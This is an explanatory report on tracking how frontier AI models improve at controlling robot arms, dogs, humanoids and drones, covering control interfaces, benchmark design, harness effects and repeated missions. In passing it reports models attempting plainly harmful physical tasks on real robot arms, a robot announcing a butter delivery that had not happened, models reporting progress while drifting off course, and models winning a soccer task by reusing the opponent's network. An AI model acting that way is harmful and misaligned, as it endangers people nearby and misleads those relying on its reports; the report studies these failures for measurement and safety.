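# How fast frontier AI models are getting better at physical tasks, and how to track it across releases

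## How a general-purpose AI model can operate a robot

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It takes in text and images and produces text, including computer code. Some of that text can be commands, which software can pass to a machine. Researchers have connected frontier models in this way to robot dogs, wheeled robots, drones, robot arms and (mostly in simulation) humanoids. They want to know how much physical autonomy the model has, meaning how much of a physical task it completes without a person steering it, correcting it or finishing the task.

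### One command, from camera to gripper

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic gave several language models control of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. One task was "put the plate on the stove". The arm has a fixed base and seven joints, which give it seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Its end effector, the working end of a robot arm, is a gripper.

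The model receives the instruction, a camera image and readings from force sensors in the gripper. It has to find the plate and the stove in the image because it isn't given their coordinates. It then outputs seven numbers. Usually, three move the gripper, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes its fingers. The numbers describe where the gripper should go, and it is a coincidence that the arm also has seven joints. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that will put the gripper there, and motor controllers drive the joints to those angles.

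After the arm moves, the model gets a new image and new force readings, then sends the next seven numbers. This returning information is called feedback, and a system that uses it to correct its movements works in a closed loop. If the fingers miss the plate, the next image shows it still on the counter, and the model can try again. In an open loop, the model would set the whole sequence of movements in advance and have no way to detect a miss.

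All the software that sits between model and robot, supplying prompts, images, tools and safety limits, is the harness.

### What the model may command

A control interface is the kind of command a model may give a robot. The plate example used one of several, which differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. The table lists these interfaces from least to most abstract.

| The model issues | Other software | Left to the model |
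|---|---|---|
| Motor forces | Passes them to the motors | Balance, timing, coordination of every joint, and the task itself |
| Gripper positions | Calculates joint angles and drives the joints to them | Locating objects, choosing each movement, grasping |
| A written program | Runs the program | Anticipating what the program will meet, and fixing it between attempts |
| A training set-up | Trains a neural network by trial and error, then runs it | Defining the reward, the practice environment and the network |
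| Commands to a pretrained policy | Produces coordinated movement | Deciding where to go and what to do next, and noticing when the policy goes wrong |

Motor forces and gripper positions are both forms of direct control, in which the model chooses each movement itself, but setting motor forces on a legged robot requires much faster commands. A Unitree Go2 robot dog has 12 joints and a Unitree G1 humanoid has 29, and the model must set the force for each one often enough to keep the robot from falling. Berman and colleagues estimated that this takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4, even with extended reasoning switched off. An arm on a fixed base can be controlled more slowly because it holds its position while the model computes.

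Code control avoids the speed problem by having the model write a program, often a short Python function that takes the latest sensor readings and returns the next action. A computer then runs that function many times a second without calling the model, so the robot has only the responses the model wrote into the program beforehand. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* traces the idea to a 2022 paper that called it "code as policy". In the same article, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg suggests it could be a bridge between conventional engineering, which is reliable but does not generalise, and newer robot models, which generalise but are not yet dependable.

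In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earned more. The trained network is a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions. A frontier model using this interface does the work of an engineer, writing the reward and setting up the training, but does not choose the robot's individual steps. The model's design choices depend on one another, and a reward that does not quite match the goal can waste hours of training.

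With a pretrained policy, somebody else has already done that training. On a robot dog, the model might send only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn, and the policy moves the legs. For arms, the usual pretrained policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. A frontier model can give the VLA its instruction in words, or it can accept, edit or replace each movement the VLA proposes. Companies that build robots already divide the work in a similar way. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts as an orchestrator, which is a language model that plans and reasons, and an executor, which is a VLA that generates the gripper positions and joint angles.

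Tests often mix these interfaces. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the models write code to drive a simulated G1, but a separate controller keeps the robot balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). "The model controls a humanoid" could describe either this test or the much harder task of setting 29 motor forces by itself, which no model in the Anthropic tests did well.

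### Frontier models and models built for robots

The two kinds of model have a common origin. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model broke a job, such as cleaning up a spill, into small steps (get a rag, go to the spill) and other software controlled the robot's movements. A year later, Google further trained an existing language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This was RT-2, the first VLA. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and could give only one to three commands a second.

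Developers made later VLAs smaller so they would run faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and computes a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. VLAs learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) through the same task hundreds of times, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, and the developers train a model on the recordings. Models trained this way move fluently, but they don't reliably plan far ahead or show transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.

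For some years, new frontier models did little for robots because robotics laboratories needed a language model only to parse commands and identify objects, and small models were already good enough at that, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) pointed out. The same article raised the possibility that frontier models above some capability threshold would start to control robots themselves. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. By specifying gripper positions directly, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

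### Simulation and hardware, help and autonomy

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Simulated trials are cheap and repeatable, and researchers can pause them. In their direct-control tests of legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model computed its next command, because every model would otherwise have failed for being too slow. Their results are therefore an upper bound on what the same models could have done with a real robot at the speeds of the time.

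Simulators also leave out conditions that robots meet in the real world. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that handled almost every floor but failed on a high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics assumed in its warehouse simulation that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, which greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed. A simulation score is still useful for comparing two models under identical conditions, but it is weak evidence that either would succeed in a real kitchen.

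Studies also differ in whether the model helps a person or works alone. An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people by randomly assigning participants to work with or without one and comparing how the groups perform. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) did this with a robot dog. In the follow-up by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), also titled *Project Fetch*, the model worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved its commands. Anthropic argues that uplift often precedes autonomy. If so, uplift would be an early sign of autonomy, though it doesn't measure it.

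*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. That excludes the large majority of industrial robots in use, which follow a script or a remote operator. A video of a robot arm working quickly and accurately is not evidence of autonomy unless the makers state what was controlling the arm.

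### Why skill at software need not carry over

When a program fails, the programmer usually gets an error message, finds everything else unchanged, and runs a corrected version. When a robot fails at a physical task, it is less likely to get an error message or leave its surroundings unchanged, so trying again is harder.

Errors accumulate over the stages of a task. Moving the plate takes roughly six: finding it, reaching it, aligning the gripper, grasping, carrying and releasing. If a model got each stage right 90% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish the task only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Feedback reduces this problem, because an arm that misses can usually reach again. A legged robot has less time to recover, since a small error in balance grows into a fall unless something corrects it at once.

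A model cannot correct some errors once it has made them. Artificial Analysis ran an extra trial with a breakable dish and told the nine models that it was fragile. Seven broke it at least once, Laurente-Ticong reports. During the *Butter-Bench* tests, a wheeled robot approached some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, but it misjudged the movement and drove off the edge.

The physical situation keeps changing while the model computes. Huxiu describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a robot dog's walking at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model could not produce commands fast enough.

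The resulting abilities are very uneven. In the simulated humanoid test, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every navigation trial, and most played the full melody on a toy piano in most trials. But none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Grasping was a persistent weakness. Every model that got a box onto a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers.

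This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is far easier to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that people repeat the claim as fact although nobody has ever checked it. The paradox is a reasonable caution against inferring physical skill from test scores, but it is a poor basis for predicting which physical task a model will manage next.

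### Why the rate matters

One reason to track this progress is economic. Rivière and Denain estimate the market for warehouse robots at $10–15 billion, growing by 15–20% a year, and the market for industrial robots at about $40 billion. They also think many people would buy a household robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at around $20,000. The value of better dexterity in factories is less clear. One view is that specialized machines and human workers already divide factory work between them, with few bottlenecks left. The counterargument is that more general robots would let smaller firms automate without a custom assembly line, which they can't afford. Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on robots, says it concentrates on industries with the highest impact on jobs and AI timelines, "so that society can prepare".

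Mistakes in controlling a robot can endanger people nearby. During the 2025 *Project Fetch* experiment, one team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres ahead. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. People made that arithmetic error, but a model controlling the robot could make it too. Sharrock and colleagues argue that measurement should start well before such robots are widely used, because developers can't contain a dangerous physical action as easily as they can isolate a program.

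Misuse is the other safety concern. In September 2026, Robocurve gave models control of real robot arms and plainly asked them to do harmful things. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 of 100 tasks and completed 34, while GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 and completed 60, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Leong (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that many of the failures came from clumsiness or overheating hardware, not caution. As models improve, clumsiness will prevent fewer of these harmful acts.

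None of this implies that capable general-purpose robots are close. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main robot-learning conference in November 2026, found real gains over the previous year that a non-expert would hardly notice. How fast successive releases are improving depends on the measure used. The same model in the same month succeeded 95% of the time with a block and 10% of the time with a puzzle piece. How far models will improve over the next few releases is hardest to predict for tasks like the laundry, where every model so far has failed every attempt and there is no trend to extend.

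## Fixing the connection between model and robot before comparing releases

Changing the control interface can change which model comes out ahead, so a claim that one model is better than another at robotics needs to specify the interface. Berman and colleagues tested several models on keeping a simulated Unitree Go2 robot dog balanced. When the models wrote a program to do it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 did about as well as the best Claude models. When the models set the motor forces themselves, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 fell far behind. In a simulated pinball game, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent neural network to play, although it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces.

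### The Embody test suite

Both results come from Embody, a suite of simulated tests that Anthropic described in July 2026. The tests covered twelve models. Six were Anthropic's own, from Claude Opus 4, the oldest, to Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest. The others were two models each from OpenAI and Google, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6+. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later, so Embody's scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

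The suite starts with small control problems in which the model balances a pendulum, drives a one-legged hopper, or keeps a ball in the air with flippers in the pinball game TwinFlipper. It then moves on to the Go2, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka Panda arm on a fixed base. The arm's tasks come from LIBERO, a public benchmark of simulated manipulation, and include the plate and stove described earlier. Depending on the robot, the models used direct control, code control, reinforcement learning or commands to a pretrained policy. Each interface had one prompt template, which the software filled in with details such as the number of joints and the force limits.

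Most combinations of a model and a test had 35 trials. The main arm tests had 200 (40 tasks with five random seeds each), and the navigation tests had 100 for each model and condition. With 35 pass-or-fail trials, a 50% success rate is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, so a small difference between consecutive releases means little.

The simulator pauses described earlier applied to the small control problems and the legged robots, under both direct and code control. According to the study's appendix, the simulator kept running during the arm tests, so Embody's scores mix two timing rules.

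### The same models through different interfaces

Embody's headline figure is a normalised average over every robot and task except navigation. It rises from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. A doubling time calculated from those two figures would combine results from some interfaces through which the newer models do well and others through which every model fails.

When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of their attempts. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200. Progress is easier to see in the sub-task score, which counts the stages a model completes even when the whole task fails. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object far more often than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and used more movements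 to correct them. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on the score used.

Results for legged robots depended heavily on the starting position. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to count it as stable balance. With direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot upright but couldn't get it up from the floor, and it never stood the robot up when the possible starting positions included lying on its back. The G1 humanoid was harder still. No model stood it up from a collapsed pose, though the later Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, were better than Opus 4 at balancing it when it was already standing.

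Scores were much higher when a pretrained policy moved the legs. For navigation, the model steered the Go2 with speed and turn commands and received periodic images from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks included searching a walled arena for a red sphere, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the markers vanished. The average score made two clear jumps, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 and from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, which reached 54 out of 100.

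Between the jumps, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored about the same on average, but their scores on single tasks changed a lot. Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 gained 24 points at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn and 11 at returning to the start, but fell from 15% to 3% at getting around invisible walls. Someone tracking a single task could therefore have reported rapid progress or a decline, depending on the task.

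### Supervising a robot policy

Embody also had each model supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, on the same 40 arm tasks. The supervising model could edit or replace the movements MolmoAct proposed.

In the same trials, every model completed far more tasks this way than under direct control, but substantially fewer than MolmoAct did by itself. A press release could truthfully cite either comparison alone.

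To find the source of the loss, the researchers counted how often each model forwarded all seven numbers of MolmoAct's proposed movement unchanged. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so most often. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct more often than it should have, and it finished behind both in this test even though it was better at controlling the arm without MolmoAct.

A model should follow the VLA only when the VLA is right, so the researchers wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed it about as often as before, which suggests they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a sizeable share of the new tasks. The size of this benefit is uncertain because MolmoAct's baseline was zero and each model had only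 36 trials.

A newer model gave a different result two months later. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a successor to the π0 model described earlier. The study compared the VLA alone, Astra alone and Astra supervising the VLA on simulated household tasks, using the same starting states for each. On simple tasks from the VLA's training, the VLA succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts both alone and with supervision, so supervision no longer lowered the success rate overall. On multi-step tasks that the VLA had not trained on, the VLA alone succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts, the supervised VLA in 9 and Astra alone in 14.

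The VLA appears to have held Astra back on those unfamiliar tasks. The comparison with Embody is loose because the model, the VLA and the tasks all changed, and 25 attempts is a small number. The results still show that a supervision score needs to be compared with runs of the VLA alone and the frontier model alone, from the same starts. Without the run by Astra alone, the pair's 9 successes against the VLA's 1 would have looked like a clear case for pairing them.

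### What raised the scores and what did not

Berman and colleagues tried giving the models better information about their surroundings. For the arm, the most useful addition was a cursor, a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cursor and query the identity and distance of the object under it. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50), and every other model also improved a lot. For navigation, the best aid was a compass, which added the robot's heading in degrees to each camera image and improved every configuration they tested.

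Neither depth maps, which show how far away each part of the scene is, nor an overlay labelling the objects made much difference. The researchers concluded that the models mainly needed better orientation, and that a few exact numbers helped more than another picture.

That conclusion may not hold for newer models. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with ordinary images, 60% with a tool that gave the exact position of any point it selected, and 67.5% with a depth map. But each figure rests on 40 attempts, so the depth map's lead over the point tool is only three successes and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that depth information in some form helped Astra, whereas the earlier models gained little from a depth map.

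An aid can also change the apparent rate of progress by helping one release and hurting another. Replacing the robot dog's forward view with a camera behind and above it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points, but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. The measured gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is thus about 14 points wider with that camera than with the forward view. Similarly, replacing images with written descriptions of the scene helped older Claude models but slightly hurt Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, presumably because these two could already extract more from the image than the description contained.

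Extra reasoning had little effect in most tests, and it made the newer models worse on the small control problems. However, it helped GPT-5.4 in locomotion and Mythos Preview in navigation, where Mythos Preview scored 40.2 at its low setting and 54.1 at its maximum. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 in navigation with no reasoning, a fixed budget or the maximum setting. If Mythos Preview had been run only at its low setting, it would have scored no better than Opus 4.6 at its best, and the results would not have shown the second of the two jumps in navigation.

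Retries mattered more. On the pendulum and in TwinFlipper, the models' first attempts were about equally good on average, with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 very slightly ahead of most later models. Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts were good. The newer models pulled ahead on later attempts by changing their approach after a failure. With only one attempt each, the same models would have shown almost no progress on these tasks from one release to the next.

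In one navigation task, the models learned a specific sequence of commands through practice but did not become better planners in general. They saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement command in advance, with no camera. Most struggled until they had practice runs on the same course. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and the Opus models improved more gradually. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs.

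The models also relied mainly on recent events. When the researchers deleted most of a trial's history, keeping only the first ten exchanges and the last six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse at the arm tasks, and some weaker models improved.

### Trials on a real robot dog

Berman and colleagues also used several models to control a physical Go2. Hardware trials have to run one at a time, so they ran few, and they described what went wrong without giving success rates.

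In one task, copied from the simulation, the robot started with its back to an overturned table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. It had to find the table and walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too early, as it had been in the simulator. Older models also let the robot drift off course and walk past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot towards the door until someone stopped it.

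The hardest test was one loop of the office hallways using only the camera. Every model failed, regardless of the harness and extra help the researchers provided. Some models steered the robot past the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly placed the robot well inside a corridor it hadn't yet entered, and turned again. Several turned too far or not far enough, lost track of the direction and headed back the way they had come. A model that completes the loop in future will have done something new, but because the test was informal and the harness kept changing, the result won't show how much of the gain came from the model.

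Visual aids had mixed effects on the real robot. With a green crosshair in the centre of its view, Opus 4.6 detected that a hallway was drifting left and corrected its heading. In another run, it treated a small trash can as safely out of the way because the can appeared left of the crosshair. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

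These runs show that some failures in the simulator also happen on hardware, but a handful of runs is too few to measure how closely the simulator and hardware agree. Physical arms also have faults that a simulator may miss. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) lists sag, calibration drift and variation in where the arm stops.

### Weaknesses in the design

Anthropic graded its own models against its competitors'. All twelve models had the same tasks, prompts and scoring code, and some results were unfavorable to Anthropic, such as Mythos Preview's poor performance with MolmoAct. But newer Claude models set their own amount of reasoning, while models from other companies ran at a high setting. Extra reasoning significantly affected GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 in the arm tests and seemed to hurt overall, so the high setting may have lowered their scores there. At publication, Anthropic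 had not yet released the code outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a university-led study, tested eight models on 456 difficult simulated tasks, then moved three of them to different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed, with 25% in Claude Code and 26% in Codex. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did worst in Google's own harness, at 24%, and best in Codex, at 29%. So a company's harness does not always favour its own model, but GPT-6 Astra's 12-point difference is larger than many differences between models. Each task had a single attempt, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

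Pausing the simulator while a model responds helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks both with the simulation paused and with it running. Without the pause, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 23 to 17, Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 15 to 5. Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from five tasks to one. A paused test can therefore show progress that would mostly disappear on a robot that has to keep moving, and models are slow enough relative to motors for this to matter.

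Giving every model the same prompt prevents a tester from helping a favourite, but the prompt may still suit one model better than another. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with four newer models, using one harness and one set of robot instructions. Gemini 4 Argon responded too slowly at high reasoning effort for a large test, so they ran it at medium and the other three at high. They state that comparisons with Argon therefore reflect both the model and this setting. Uniform prompts work best for comparing successive releases from one developer. Finding the most that a particular model can do requires tuning the prompt for it, which should be a separate test.

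Some of the tasks were also familiar to the models, because pendulums and hoppers are standard exercises in reinforcement learning and solutions to them are common in training text. Berman and colleagues invented the game TwinFlipper to avoid this problem, but later models can train on anything written about it since July 2026. LIBERO is also public. A tester who wants to follow releases over several years therefore needs some tasks that stay private.

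Models can also find solutions within the test itself. In one soccer task run by Wang and colleagues, models with full access to the simulator had to control two humanoids. Without a GPU for training, the models reused the neural network that made the opposing team walk in every win.

### What to hold constant between releases

Small changes in settings can matter as much as a new model. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated arm tasks, three times each, changing one setting at a time and keeping the best choice before moving to the next. The model succeeded 21.7% of the time with the worst configuration and 96.7% with the best.

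If a condition has to change, the tester should rerun the older model under the new condition. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the old and new scores are not comparable, and the tester should start a new series. The checklist below gives an example of each condition's effect, or of a problem it caused. Some of these examples rest on very few trials, especially those from Huang and colleagues, who ran each configuration once on ten tasks, or on four layouts for the memory test.

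| Condition | Hold constant and record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control interface | Type of command, such as joint angles or gripper positions | Huang and colleagues: 9 of 10 successes with gripper positions and 8 of 10 with joint angles, but 32 minutes per task against 20 |
| Length of each command | Number of control steps before the model gets new images | Wu and colleagues: 58.3% success with 8 steps, 21.7% with 30 |
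| Cameras | Number, position and resolution | Wu and colleagues: 65% with two views, 30% without the wrist camera; sharper images raised 65% to 83.3% |
| Other information | Depth, compass, object positions, gripper dimensions | Huang and colleagues: 7 of 10 successes without the gripper's dimensions and advice on contact, 9 of 10 with them |
| Prompt and examples | Full text, and any demonstrations | Zhou and colleagues: 64% without a demonstration, 86% with video frames, written steps and recorded movements |
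| Memory | How much of the trial's history the model keeps | Huang and colleagues: success in 4 of 4 layouts with history, 2 of 4 without |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether the model can change it | Wu and colleagues: 58.3% at medium, 51.7% at high, 65% at extra high |
| Pretrained policy | Its version, and which system has the final decision | Wu and colleagues: 90% for Astra alone, 58.3% when it chose when to hand over to a VLA, 96.7% when it refined the VLA's proposals |
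| Clock | Paused, slowed or running | Wang and colleagues: models chose direct control in 61% of sampled attempts with a paused clock, but wrote programs in 97% with a running one |
| Resets and retries | Number allowed, and whether the score is the best run or the average run | Wang and colleagues: unlimited resets raised Astra from 28% to 53%, more than exact object positions did (45%) |
| Action budget | Number of commands before the trial ends, and any time limit | Huang and colleagues: all four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because failed grasps used up the budget |
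| Starting state | Robot pose, object layout and lighting | Huang and colleagues: a different starting pose cost the four models between 6 and 20 points out of 100 |
| Harness and provider | Software version, and the service that runs the model | Berman and colleagues: one provider silently limited requests to 50 images, so they excluded it |
| Scoring | Definition of success, and any credit for partial completion | The Galbot Team: Astra's direct control had a 26% success rate but a sub-task score of 38 out of 100 |

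## Repeating the same mission with newer models: a robot dog, a butter delivery and a drone

A mission is a complete job for a robot, such as fetching a ball or delivering a package. To measure progress, a tester states the mission's goal, splits it into stages, sets a baseline, and repeats the test whenever a developer releases a new model. The runs are comparable if the tester keeps the conditions in the checklist above constant, but what the comparison means depends on the choice of stages and baseline.

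The goal needs an end point that any two observers would agree on, which "help out in the office" lacks. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models in real jobs, chose a butter delivery. A wheeled robot has 15 minutes to leave its charging dock, go to the kitchen, wait for a person to confirm the pick-up, take the butter to a marked place, wait for confirmation again and return to the dock.

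Stages are necessary because a model that fails early never reaches the later steps. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs first designed the delivery as one long test in which the robot could travel at most four metres per command. The models couldn't break a longer trip into short legs, so the researchers learned nothing about how the models would have handled the rest of the delivery. In the final version, the researchers tested five stages separately and kept the four-metre limit for only one.

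The baseline is usually how well people do on the same mission, so its meaning depends on who they are and what tools they have. The robot dog's baseline came from novices, the butter delivery's from people steering the robot remotely, and the drone's from AI experts using coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs).

### A robot dog that has to fetch a ball

In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues gave eight Anthropic researchers, none with much robotics experience, one day to make a robot dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. They randomly assigned four of the researchers to a team with Claude and the other four to a team with only the internet.

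The teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller, mainly to get used to the robot. They then had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. Finally, they had to write a program that made the robot find and fetch the ball with nobody steering. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

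Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest one because it believed a false claim online. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, it wrote its steering program and found a way to track the robot's position faster than the team with Claude. But its program was worse, because it showed the operator occasional still images while the other team's streamed video. A completion time is therefore hard to interpret unless the test also sets a minimum standard for the finished work.

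In June 2026 Ilie and colleagues published a rerun in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. They ran three trials in Claude Code with reasoning set to maximum. They dropped the handheld controller, and they checked that the model's program worked but didn't time a person using it to steer the ball home. That left five tasks with times to compare.

| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
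|---|---|---|---|
| The four that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five | Did not finish all five | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |

The model's times varied little between trials, except that one attempt at detecting the ball took much longer, probably because the model chose an outdated detection algorithm. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, about as many as the team without Claude (1,136) and about a tenth as many as the team with Claude (10,309).

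### Why "20 times faster" is not a rate of progress

Ilie and colleagues describe Opus 4.7 as about 20 times faster than the faster human team, which is consistent with the ratios in the table: 19 on four tasks and 22 on all five. The ratio compares a model with four novices using the robot for the first time, so it does not show a twentyfold improvement in Claude over the ten months between the two tests.

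Before the 2025 trial, the researchers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, their best model at the time, could do the tasks by itself. It failed at the first step because it couldn't work out how to connect to the robot. Opus 4.7 completed all five tasks. That is a large change, but we can't calculate a speed-up between the two releases because Opus 4.1 has no completion time.

Opus 4.1 may also have been closer to success than its result suggests. If its only weakness was connecting to the robot, it might have done reasonably well at the remaining tasks. A tester could check this by connecting the robot for the model and timing those tasks. Testing the releases in between, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

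The human times are also an imperfect baseline, because they come from only two teams working for a single day. The participants used Claude every day in their jobs, so losing it probably disoriented the team without it more than it would have people who had never relied on it. The ratio of nearly 38 between Opus 4.7 and that team is therefore even less informative than the ratio of 19.

Neither the people's programs nor Opus 4.7's fetched the ball. Opus 4.7's program could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the fake grass, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the handheld controller fetched it after some practice, because they could see the ball drift off course and adjust the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task is possible on this hardware. Ilie and colleagues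 think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and extra supporting software, but this is a developer's forecast about its own product.

Fetching the ball is now the most useful part of the test because it has a known solution that no model in the study reached. The other tasks can measure little further progress. If a newer model finished them in six minutes instead of twelve, that would be weak evidence that it was better at operating a robot.

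### Delivering butter

*Butter-Bench* gave models and people the same controls. The robot could already map its surroundings and avoid obstacles, and the model chose commands such as driving forward, rotating, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. Three people steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. This is a fairer comparison than the one in Project Fetch, although the interface suited models better than people. Sharrock and colleagues say this is why the models finished every task faster.

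Each model attempted each task five times, so each run accounts for 20 percentage points in the table. The column for people gives the three operators' success rates.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to hold butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
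| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for someone to confirm the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a route in legs of up to four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 95% |

The models did worst at tasks that depended on people. When the recipient had left the place marked on the map, the robot was supposed to notice and ask where the person had gone. No model ever did. Grok 4 once announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it.

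Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robotics. It averaged 27%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best general-purpose model, and they concluded that the extra training had not helped. The evidence for this is weak because the difference is 8 successes against 12 in 30 runs, and Gemini ER 1.5 may have been built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than Pro and has response times similar to those of ER 1.5.

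These scores are from October 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Andon Labs does not appear to have published *Butter-Bench* results for any later release. The test is a good candidate for a rerun because the robot is a standard commercial product and the human baseline already exists.

### Finding and following a person with a drone

Andon Labs did test a long series of models on another mission, Drone-Bench, which Anthropic's *Project Pilot* described in July 2026. The model must make a small four-rotor drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. This ability could help search and rescue teams, but also anyone who wanted to spy on people. Anthropic chose the mission because it is more relevant to policy than fetching a beach ball.

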